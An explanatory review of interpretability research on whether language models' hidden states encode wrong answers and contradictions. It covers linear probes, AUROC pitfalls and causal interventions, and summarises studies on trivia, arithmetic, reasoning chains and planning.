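# Internal representations of error and contradiction in language models

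## What does it mean for a model to represent an error?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, computes with them, and turns the result back into text. Researchers have found that the numbers in between, which users don't see, often carry information about mistakes. They can use these numbers to predict, better than by guessing, whether an answer is wrong or a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, even when the text sounds fluent and confident. Research on these internal representations of error is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute to produce their outputs.

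Ding and Zhang (2026) give a typical case in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model from Alibaba, a question set in a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The premises supported "Yes", but the model answered "No", as most people would about the real world. Yet a simple classifier that read the model's internal numbers at that moment returned "Yes". This could mean that the model knew the right answer and failed to give it, but that depends on what the classifier read, how well it does on new cases, and whether the model uses the same information.

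### Hidden states

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of the Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information only from earlier positions in the text. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network, then processes each position separately.

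Most later work follows the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave of this process. Each part reads the current vector and adds its own result to it, so that the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. They call this running sum the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing h(ℓ) for the vector after layer ℓ:

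a = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = a + MLP(a)

A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. A 32-layer model that reads a thousand tokens produces 32,000 of them. Researchers often study the state at the last token of the prompt, because it can draw on the whole prompt and the model uses that position to predict the next word. Each layer adds to the hidden state, and what it adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so information can pass through every layer without affecting the answer.

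After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a fixed matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

For a yes/no question, only the scores for YES and NO matter, and the difference between them is the logit margin. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) writes this margin as m = u·h, where h is the final hidden state and u is the matrix row for YES minus the row for NO. If the model has to choose between those two words, it answers YES whenever m is above zero. The answer therefore depends only on the component of h along the fixed direction u.

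### Probes

A linear probe reads a hidden state along a different direction, one that a researcher fits to examples:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h. The probe multiplies w and h entry by entry, sums the products, adds b, and applies the function sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) to get a score between 0 and 1. To build a probe for wrong answers, a researcher collects hidden states from many answers and labels each state 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. The researcher then adjusts w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, until the scores fit the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights.

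A probe with thousands of weights and sometimes only a few hundred training examples can fit its training labels by accident, so only its scores on held-out data count. How the data is split also matters. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed hidden states taken from written-out chains of reasoning. States from one chain resemble each other, so a probe tested on states from the same chains it was trained on would look better than it is. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore divided the questions, rather than the individual states, into five parts, and scored each part with a probe trained on the other four.

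Researchers began training probes on language representations in the mid-2010s. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), places the method's richest period between 2016 and 2019, when most of the questions were grammatical, such as whether a classifier can recover a word's syntactic category from a layer's activations. Work on truth and error came later. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed that models can estimate the probability that their own answers are correct. Burns and colleagues (2022) found directions in hidden states that separate true from false without labels, by requiring that a statement and its negation be classified oppositely. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on labelled activations to detect false statements. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, found that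 models often invent an answer when the passage they are given contains none, even though a linear probe on their hidden states can distinguish such questions from answerable ones. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 extended this work to newer models and harder tests.

### Scoring a detector

If a probe is meant to score wrong answers higher than correct ones, its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the fraction of pairs of one wrong and one correct answer that it ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and three correct answers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The probe ranks five of the six pairs correctly, missing only the pair with 0.6 and 0.7, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

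AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which is useful when one class is rare. In the Llama data of Mehrafarin and Konstas, only 17% of the states on average belonged to the class of interest, so a classifier that always gave the other label would be right 83% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5. However, AUROC can't be used to choose the threshold for raising an alarm.

The AUROC also depends on which pairs are counted. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. (An agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools and reads the result of each action.) The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the attempts and assigns each task its failure rate would give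 0.1 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.9 to every attempt at the hard one. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success on the easy one, so the predictor correctly scores the failure higher. Another 18 pairs come from within one task; they are ties and contribute 9. In the last pair, the failure is on the easy task and the success on the hard one, so the predictor ranks them wrongly. The pooled AUROC, computed over all attempts together, is 90/100 = 0.90.

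Within either task the same predictor gets exactly 0.5. The within-task AUROC makes this visible by comparing only attempts at the same task. If task t has S_t successes, F_t failures and an AUROC of A_t, then

A_within = Σ S_t F_t A_t / Σ S_t F_t

and the pooled figure is a mixture, A_pooled = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross, where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. In the example w is 18%. In the main collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, where they also held the model fixed within each unit, w never exceeded 0.07%. A pooled AUROC on such data is almost wholly a comparison between different tasks or different models. The same trap exists for plain question answering, since a probe that separates hard questions from easy ones can score well without ever telling a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

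### Four kinds of signal

Talk of models "representing errors" covers at least four situations, and a probe that works for one of them need not work for another.

The model's own answer may be wrong, as when someone asks for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". The answer is labeled wrong because it doesn't match the facts, and the input may contain no error. If the model learned a falsehood in training, it may hold no contrary information for a probe to detect.

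The input may contradict the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and stores in its weights. For example, a document might place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Either side of such a knowledge conflict can be right, since a recent newspaper may well report something that changed after the model was trained. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) studies these conflicts by applying logistic-regression probes to the residual stream and to what attention and the MLP each add to it.

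The input may contradict itself, as when a contract allows thirty days for payment in one clause and sixty in another. World knowledge does not help the model detect this kind of error. The model has to combine information from two distant passages, and attention is the only part of a layer that can do this.

An observation may also contradict what an agent expected. For example, an agent runs a command to delete a file, but the file still appears in the next directory listing. Detecting a failed action differs from detecting a false sentence because the conflict is between the new input and the expected result of the agent's own earlier step.

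The smoking question shows how easily these are confused. Its premises contradict the model's parametric knowledge, and the model's answer is wrong given those premises. The probe that Ding and Zhang trained decodes only which answer the premises support. It does not detect the conflict, and an experimenter can use it to identify the mistake only by comparing its output with the model's answer. Detecting directly that an answer is wrong would take a different probe, and the existence of either probe does not guarantee the other. On a yes/no question, an answer is wrong when it differs from the right answer, and no single weighted sum of the two can express that mismatch. A linear probe can therefore detect wrongness only if the model has already computed something close to the comparison.

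### Decodable and used

A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from hidden states on held-out data. The model uses the property if removing or changing that information would change its output. The probing literature has long worried that a property can be decodable without being used. The residual stream may hold information that later layers never read. The probe may also rely on a simpler cue that correlates with the property. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests from hidden states on the prompt, before the model writes any code, but finds that prompt length alone predicts this better than chance. Or the probe may have learned to do the task itself.

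*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model's representations or the probe's own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the probes on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label from the same set of 45. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed on the control task only by memorising them. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks is called its selectivity. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence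 about ELMo. This is one reason most work on error signals uses linear probes. Selectivity helps establish whether information is accessible in the representation, but researchers have to intervene on the representation to show that the model uses that information.

One intervention is to remove the information. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues with the basic test: find the direction that a probe reads, delete it from the hidden states, and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Slobodkin and colleagues did this for unanswerable questions in the model Flan-UL2. Its F1 score for recognising them, which combines the share it catches with how often it is right when it declines to answer, fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Exact-match accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the deletion did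 some other damage, but the larger drop was in recognising unanswerable questions, as expected if the model relied on the deleted information.

Activation patching replaces information instead of deleting it. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts and three runs. In the first two runs, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the hidden state at one layer and position with the state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to "Paris", that state was sufficient to carry the difference between the prompts. If the output doesn't change, the relevant information was elsewhere. However, a hidden state holds many kinds of information at once, and a successful patch does not show which of them changed the output.

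Steering is a narrower intervention, in which the experimenter adds a chosen direction v to the hidden state, h′ = h + αv, with α setting the strength. A common choice of v is the mean hidden state over examples with some property minus the mean over examples without it. Barez and colleagues treat a consistent change in behaviour as evidence that the direction has causal influence, but add that steering can be brittle across tasks and models and that pushing along one direction may disturb several features at once. Mehrafarin and Konstas found similar brittleness with a related method, which rotates the hidden state towards a target direction. Directions built separately for each question raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 85%, while the average of those directions over a task left it at 46%. They built each direction from states already known to lead to the correct answer, so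 the gain does not show how to answer new questions. Failure to steer is also weak evidence, because the weights of a good probe need not point along the difference between the two classes, and pushing along them can miss a representation that the model uses.

Ding and Zhang applied nearly all of these tests to their own finding. On 80 questions whose premises defy common sense, the probe recovered the supported answer at least 96.9% of the time in each of eight models, while the models' own answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels did far worse. But the direction depends partly on wording, since a probe fitted to one phrasing of the questions averaged only 67% on other phrasings.

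The evidence that the model uses the direction is more mixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, deleting it removed 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for a question and for the same question with cause and effect exchanged. But the direction was derived from the differences between such pairs, so deleting it was bound to make them more alike. Erasing all linearly decodable information about the label removed only 22%. Changing the state along that one direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Copying in a whole hidden state from a matched common-sense question corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers, well above the controls, but this was at layer 27, one of the last in the model, where the copied state may contain little more than the other question's finished answer. The supported answer can be decoded from these models, at least for the phrasings tested, but these interventions leave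 open whether Qwen2.5-7B uses it when answering.

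## Can hidden states show that a model's answer is wrong?

Most experiments on wrong answers train a probe on a model's graded answers to thousands of questions. The results depend heavily on which token the probe reads and on whether researchers compare right and wrong answers to the same question or to different questions.

### Reading the answer tokens

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their ten datasets ranged from trivia and arithmetic to Winobias, in which the model must say which of two professions a pronoun refers to, sometimes against a gender stereotype. The models answered in free text using greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. Orgad and colleagues left out refusals, labelled every other answer right or wrong, and trained logistic-regression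 probes on up to 10,000 answers per dataset.

Earlier probes had mostly read the last token of the question or the last token of the reply. But a model asked for the capital of Connecticut may reply that it is Hartford and then go on about the city for several sentences. Orgad and colleagues looked instead at the exact answer tokens, meaning those whose replacement would change whether the answer is correct (here, "Hartford"). They compared the probes with scores computed from the output alone, such as the lowest probability among the answer tokens. Another of these scores, P(True), is the probability that the model gives to "True" when someone shows it its own answer and asks whether it is correct. For the instruction-tuned Mistral, the AUROCs were:

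| Source of the score | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe, last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Best score from the output | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

This is partly because each token can attend only to the text so far, so the state at the end of the question cannot depend on which answer the model goes on to give. If the model samples its answers, it may get the same question right once and wrong the next time, but a score read before the answer is identical for both. At best, that score measures how well the model tends to do on such a question. After the answer, the model has other words to predict, which probably weakens the signal. Across the tokens of a reply, the AUROC started high just after the question, fell as the reply began, peaked at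 the exact answer, then dropped before recovering a little towards the end.

The way Orgad and colleagues located answers could inflate the results for the new position. On open-ended questions, they found correct answers by matching them to the answer key, but used a language model to extract wrong ones. A probe could in principle detect that difference. On Winobias, which has only two possible answers per question, simple rules locate both right and wrong answers, and the gain over the last token was still 10 points. The extraction step is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

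The probe's advantage over the output probabilities varied much more between tasks. On TriviaQA, the lowest probability among the answer tokens reached an AUROC of 0.85 for base Mistral, compared with 0.84 for the probe, and both reached 0.82 for base Llama. On Winobias, a pronoun task, the lowest token probability reached 0.58 for base Mistral and 0.53 for base Llama, while the probe reached 0.89 and 0.91. When a base model recalls a fact, its output probabilities may therefore already contain what the probe finds, but they contain very little of it on the pronoun task.

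The probes also transferred badly. Orgad and colleagues tested each one on the other nine datasets and scored transfer as the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, to allow for directions that flip between datasets. This measure can't fall below 0.5, so although most of the scores exceeded 0.5, they are weak evidence for a single, general truth signal. When Orgad and colleagues subtracted the AUROC that the lowest logit among the answer tokens achieves on the same data, few of the probes had any advantage left. Those that did were mostly trained and tested on datasets that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two sets of common-sense puzzles. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness. Anyone who wants to catch errors in, say, legal answers would then need graded legal answers to train on.

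### Different ways of being wrong

A model may give the same wrong answer every time or a different one at each attempt. Orgad and colleagues drew 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes on the hidden state from the greedy answer to separate each pattern from the others.

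| Pattern over 30 samples | AUROC, range over four models |
|---|---|
| Refuses at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Correct at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

These probes are good at predicting when a model will give different answers to the same question, but they are weakest at detecting wrong answers that the model gives consistently. Users most need a warning about those errors because asking again would not expose them either.

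Orgad and colleagues also used the error probe to pick the answer it rated most likely to be correct from the 30 samples for each question. Accuracy changed little on questions the model already mostly got right. It rose by 30 to 40 points in some other groups, including questions where the model usually repeated one wrong answer but had produced the right one at least once. Question difficulty can't explain the probe's choices, because all 30 candidates answer the same question.

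The size of the gain depends partly on how the groups were formed. If a model gives the same wrong answer in more than half of its samples, a majority vote must fail and greedy decoding usually will too, so another selection method can hardly do worse. Still, accuracy also rose on all three full datasets, and the probe had some ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one when the model favored the wrong one.

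### Knowledge as a ranking

Some of the same researchers then built a formal measure on this kind of comparison. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, start from a question q, a set A of correct answers (including different wordings of the same answer) and a set W of plausible wrong ones. A scoring function S uses the model in some way to give each answer a number. Then

K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| × |W|)

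where a runs over the correct answers and w over the wrong ones. K is thus the share of correct–incorrect pairs that the scoring function ranks rightly. A stricter version, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. The full definition also averages K over different phrasings of the question, although in their experiments Gekhman and colleagues used one phrasing each. For a single question, K is the AUROC of the scores, except that a tie counts as a failure instead of half a success. Its average over questions is therefore a kind of within-task AUROC in which every question has equal weight.

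The same formula works for any scoring function, which makes it possible to compare them. An external function may use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. An internal function may use hidden states as well. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia, and the candidates are two wordings of the correct answer and three wrong cities, with these invented scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
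|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | yes | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Canberra, ACT | yes | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Sydney | no | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Melbourne | no | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Perth | no | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Two correct answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. Output probability ranks "Canberra" above Melbourne and Perth but below Sydney, and ranks "Canberra, ACT" above only Perth. It therefore orders three of the six pairs correctly, so K = 0.50. The probe ranks "Canberra" above all three wrong cities and "Canberra, ACT" above two of them, so it orders five pairs correctly and K = 0.83. The relative gap is (0.83 − 0.50)/0.50, or about 67%. K* is 0 for both. The model would most often answer "Sydney", although the probe scores "Canberra" highest.

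Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function gets a higher average K than every external one, by a statistically significant margin. They tested this on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers, and another language model judged which were correct. If the reference answer was not among the samples, Gekhman and colleagues added it by hand. For the internal function, they trained a linear probe on pairs of answers to the same question, one a correct greedy answer from the model and the other a wrong sampled answer, so that the probe had to learn a difference between answers.

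The external functions were the probability of the whole answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The probe beat all three for every model and every type of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external function, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external function, and for Llama it came fairly close to the probe. So when asked, models can recognise some correct answers that they are unlikely to produce.

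One real example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its designation with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. There were two correct and four wrong candidate answers, which made eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Output probability ranked three of these pairs correctly, P(True) five, and the probe all eight. But the probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected every candidate, including the correct ones. Like AUROC, K depends only on the order of the scores, so a high K does not guarantee that the probe can tell whether a single answer is wrong.

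"Volvo Buses" also never appeared among Gemma's 1,000 samples. In about 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues describe these as facts that a model knows perfectly but practically never states. This may overstate what the model knows, because the reference answer is the only candidate the model did not write, and a probe that happened to favour well-formed official names could rank it first for that reason.

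Using the probe to choose among sampled answers improved accuracy modestly. Averaged over the three models, greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, choosing the most probable sampled answer gave 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe scored highest gave 23.7%. Choosing with the probe would have given 32.0% if the reference answer had been added to the candidates, but that requires already knowing the correct answer.

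Some of the 40% gap may reflect the probe's training rather than "hidden knowledge". The probe was trained on labelled examples of the same four types of question, while the three external scores were not trained. The definition also requires the internal function to beat every possible external function, and the experiment tested only three. The experiment does show that a simple function of the hidden state can rank answers to the same question better than the usual scores based on the output.

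### Errors in calculation

Calculations make a cleaner test than trivia because the experimenter can generate as many problems as needed and knows every intermediate result. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on synthetic word problems. Each problem defined several quantities in terms of one another, and a good solution computed only those the final question required. After the model read the question but before it wrote the first step, they tested whether a probe could tell from its hidden states which quantities were necessary.

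On questions unlike those in training, the model sometimes computed quantities it did not need. Over all quantities in these problems, the probe was right about whether a quantity was needed about 90% of the time or more. For the quantities that the model later computed needlessly, it was right only 17% to 49% of the time, depending on the test set, because the hidden state had usually marked them as necessary from the start. An experimenter who knows the solution can therefore predict an unnecessary step before the model writes anything, but the hidden state contained only the mistaken plan and no sign that it was mistaken.

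In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model, additions of two three-digit numbers, such as 327 + 471, and read the hidden state at the equals sign. The model writes numbers digit by digit, so its next output was the first digit of its answer. They trained one set of probes to predict the digit the model would write and another to predict the correct digit.

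A probe that predicted the digit as a single weighted sum did poorly. In the later layers, the states for different digits lie roughly on a circle, with 9 next to 0. A circular probe projects the state onto a plane, using two lists of weights, and converts the resulting angle θ into a digit:

digit = 10 × θ/2π, with θ = atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h)

In the last layers, this simple probe decoded the model's own digit with about 92% accuracy and the correct digit with more than 90%. A small neural network and logistic regression with separate weights for each digit did about as well. Sun and colleagues had balanced their 800 additions so that the model got half of them wrong, so a probe that finds the correct digit 90% of the time must find it for at least about 80% of the additions the model got wrong.

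However, the probe might have learned to add, since the hidden state contains the two input numbers and a probe could extract them and compute the sum itself. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5, where a small neural network could already read each digit of the inputs with 88% to 100% accuracy. If probes were doing the addition, they should have found the sum there too, but they succeeded only in much deeper layers. This is evidence against the idea but doesn't rule it out, because reading six digits separately is easier than adding the two numbers, and a probe might finish a sum that the model had half completed. Sun and colleagues similarly conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result that the model fails to decode fully into its answer.

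With both digits available, an error detector only has to compare them. Sun and colleagues tested pairs of probes that flag an error when their outputs differ, and a small neural network trained directly to tell right answers from wrong ones. Most of these detectors were more than 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained only on bare sums were also about 85% accurate on word problems in which the model wrote out its additions as equations, so detectors can transfer when the underlying operation stays the same.

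Sun and colleagues found that detecting errors did little to help the model correct them. On 685 written-out steps, the best detector flagged 178 that were wrong and 22 that were right. They then told the model that each flagged step looked suspicious and had it recompute the step. The most successful wording corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps intact.

### Intermediate answers in long reasoning

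Reasoning models write long chains of thought in which they often reach an answer, express doubt about it, and try another approach. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this to get many graded answers from each problem. They cut the chains at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash find the answer in each piece and judge whether it was correct. They then trained a probe to predict that judgment from the last-layer hidden state at the end of the piece. The probe was a small neural network, though a linear one often did as well. They studied QwQ-32B and five models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

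For the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, the AUROC was 0.82 on the school math problems of GSM8K, 0.84 on the harder MATH set and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version exceeded 0.9 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but that test contained only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems. Probes trained on either GSM8K or MATH worked well on the other, but one trained on GSM8K reached only 0.56 on the logic puzzles.

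Zhang and colleagues also asked whether the scores could serve as probabilities. A probe is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it scores near 0.8 are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual shares of correct answers. For the Llama version, it was 0.03 on MATH, a very good result, but rose to 0.28 when they applied the same probe to AIME. A threshold chosen on one set of problems may therefore correspond to a quite different accuracy on another.

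The hidden states held some information about whether an intermediate answer was correct before the model had given it. Zhang and colleagues tested a classifier on states from different points in the text leading up to intermediate answers on MATH. Its accuracy was 14 points below its peak a tenth of the way through that text and 5 points below it just before the end. The peak was 79%, but about 77% of the intermediate answers were correct, so a classifier that always predicted "correct" would have done nearly as well. The AUROC is therefore better evidence here than accuracy.

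They then used the probe to stop the model early. The Llama version worked through MATH problems, and as soon as the probe's score for an intermediate answer passed a threshold, that answer became final. With a threshold of 0.85, accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for the full reasoning chains, and the model wrote 24% fewer tokens. A threshold of 0.9 kept accuracy at 88.6% and saved 19% of the tokens. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, while the probe gave 87.4% for the same number of tokens.

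Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is right but don't use that information efficiently. The savings from stopping early with a probe show that the models often kept writing after reaching an answer that an outside observer could have accepted. The savings could arise without a signal specific to the answer, though, because a probe that only recognised easy problems would also stop early where the first answer is usually right. The probe's advantage over a fixed stopping point doesn't rule out this explanation, because a fixed stopping point treats easy and hard problems alike.

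### Judging plans

In planning problems, a model has to work out which actions a situation allows, what they change and whether a goal can be reached. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a linear probe to predict from hidden states whether a candidate answer was valid, and compared the probe's predictions with the model's own verdicts on the same answers. On average across Qwen3.5 models of different sizes, the probe was right 66% of the time and the models were right 50% of the time.

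The probe was right and the model wrong in 32.0% of cases, and both were wrong in 18.0%. Both were therefore right in 34%, and only the model was right in the remaining 16%. Following the probe instead of the model would correct two errors for each new one. The probe's accuracy also varied widely between tasks. It reached 88% for predicting what an action changes, but only about 58% for deciding whether an action could ever become possible or naming a fact that must be true at some point in every successful plan.

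Huang and colleagues call the cases where only the probe is right "externalization failures", which suggests that the model has the answer but does not express it. However, the model's stated verdicts are only 50% accurate, which is easy to beat. A model could score that on an even mix of valid and invalid candidates by answering "valid" to nearly all of them, and a trained probe would correct this bias without much knowledge of planning. They describe the probe's training only briefly, so it is hard to judge how much of the gap between the probe and the verdicts comes from such a bias.

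A later experiment of theirs partly tests this. They gave the largest Qwen3.5 model a computed list of everything reachable from the starting position. They expected the list to help most where both the probe and the model had been wrong, because the model seemed to lack the information in those cases. The list corrected 14.3% of them and 12.2% of the supposed externalization failures, where the probe had been right and the model wrong. That difference is well within chance. On these tasks, at least, the model responded to help about equally whether or not the probe had been correct.

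## Do these signals track truth, or familiarity and difficulty?

A probe trained on right and wrong answers learns whatever separates them in its training data, which need not be correctness. Models make more mistakes about obscure people than famous ones, and more on hard problems than easy ones, so a probe that detected only obscurity or difficulty would still do well on a mixed set of questions. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that a linear boundary separates truthful from hallucinated states in three chat models, where a hallucination is a fluent statement that the facts do not support. That boundary could reflect obscurity or difficulty rather than truth.

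### Recalled and invented answers

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something or inventing it, rather than whether its answer is true. For example, a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is wrong, but it has learned a great deal about Obama, much of it involving Chicago. A model that has never read about Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland is inventing the answer.

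They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each complete 12,293 sentences about the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in Wikidata. To sort the wrong answers, they ran each prompt again while blocking attention to the person's name, and measured how far the prediction moved. If P is the model's normal distribution over next tokens, Q the distribution with the name blocked, and M their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

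JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

It is zero when blocking the name changes nothing. Cheang and colleagues used its average over the correct answers as the threshold between two kinds of error:

| Class | Rule | Answers from Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Factual association | Correct | 3,506 |
| Associated hallucination | Wrong, divergence above the threshold | 1,406 |
| Unassociated hallucination | Wrong, divergence not above it | 7,381 |

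When a model recalls a fact about a person, its early layers add information to the hidden states of the name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the prompt, and later layers turn it into an answer. Cheang and colleagues corrupted the hidden states at each stage and found that associated errors depend on the same route. When the name is unfamiliar and the model invents an answer (an unassociated error), little information reaches the last token, so its state depends mostly on the prompt's wording, which many other prompts share. At layer 25 of Llama, the average cosine similarity between states (1 if they point the same way) was about 0.5 among the unassociated errors, and about 0.2 among both the correct answers and the associated errors. A probe can therefore find the unassociated errors because they cluster together, while the associated errors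 are scattered among the correct answers.

To test detectors, they trained on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers at a time and tested on 200 of each. The AUROCs for Llama were:

| Source of the score | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe, last token of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe, attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
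| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

For Mistral, the last-token probe reached 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones. Asking the same question five times and checking whether the answers agreed gave a similar split, about 0.62 and 0.84.

Part of this result follows from the labels, because associated errors are defined as those that depend on the name more than the average correct answer does, which makes them likely to resemble recall. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention and treat the other interventions as independent support, but corrupting the name's hidden states affects the answer largely through the same attention. Their data on popularity are better evidence because they involve no intervention. Among the people with the fewest page views, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among those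 with the most, the figures were 34% and 14%. The associated share of all errors therefore rises from about 1% for the least viewed people to nearly 30% for the most viewed.

An AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, so the hidden states contain some information about associated errors that the output probability does not. The probe seems to have used hidden states from the end of the prompt, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the answer itself, so a probe placed there might do better. Still, an AUROC gap of 0.24 between two kinds of error is hard to reconcile with a general signal for falsehood.

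Refusal training showed the same difference. After Llama was trained to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, with correct answers left unchanged, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, so it did no better than chance at separating associated errors from correct answers.

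### More realistic falsehoods

False test statements can also be less familiar than true ones. Azaria and Mitchell's influential 2023 dataset contained falsehoods such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", made by putting a random wrong value into a template. A probe might classify this sentence as false only because people rarely write anything like it. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, first reproduced the original results and then made the statements harder in two ways.

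In one, they chose false statements that the model itself found plausible. They measured this with perplexity, which for a sentence of n tokens is

PP = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ))

where p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. For each true statement, they filled the template with every other value in the data and computed all the perplexities. They kept the fact only if the true version was among the most plausible tenth of the candidates, a rough sign that the model knew it. They then sampled a false version from those with a perplexity less than 10% above that of the true one, favouring the most plausible. False statements in the new set often had lower perplexity than true ones.

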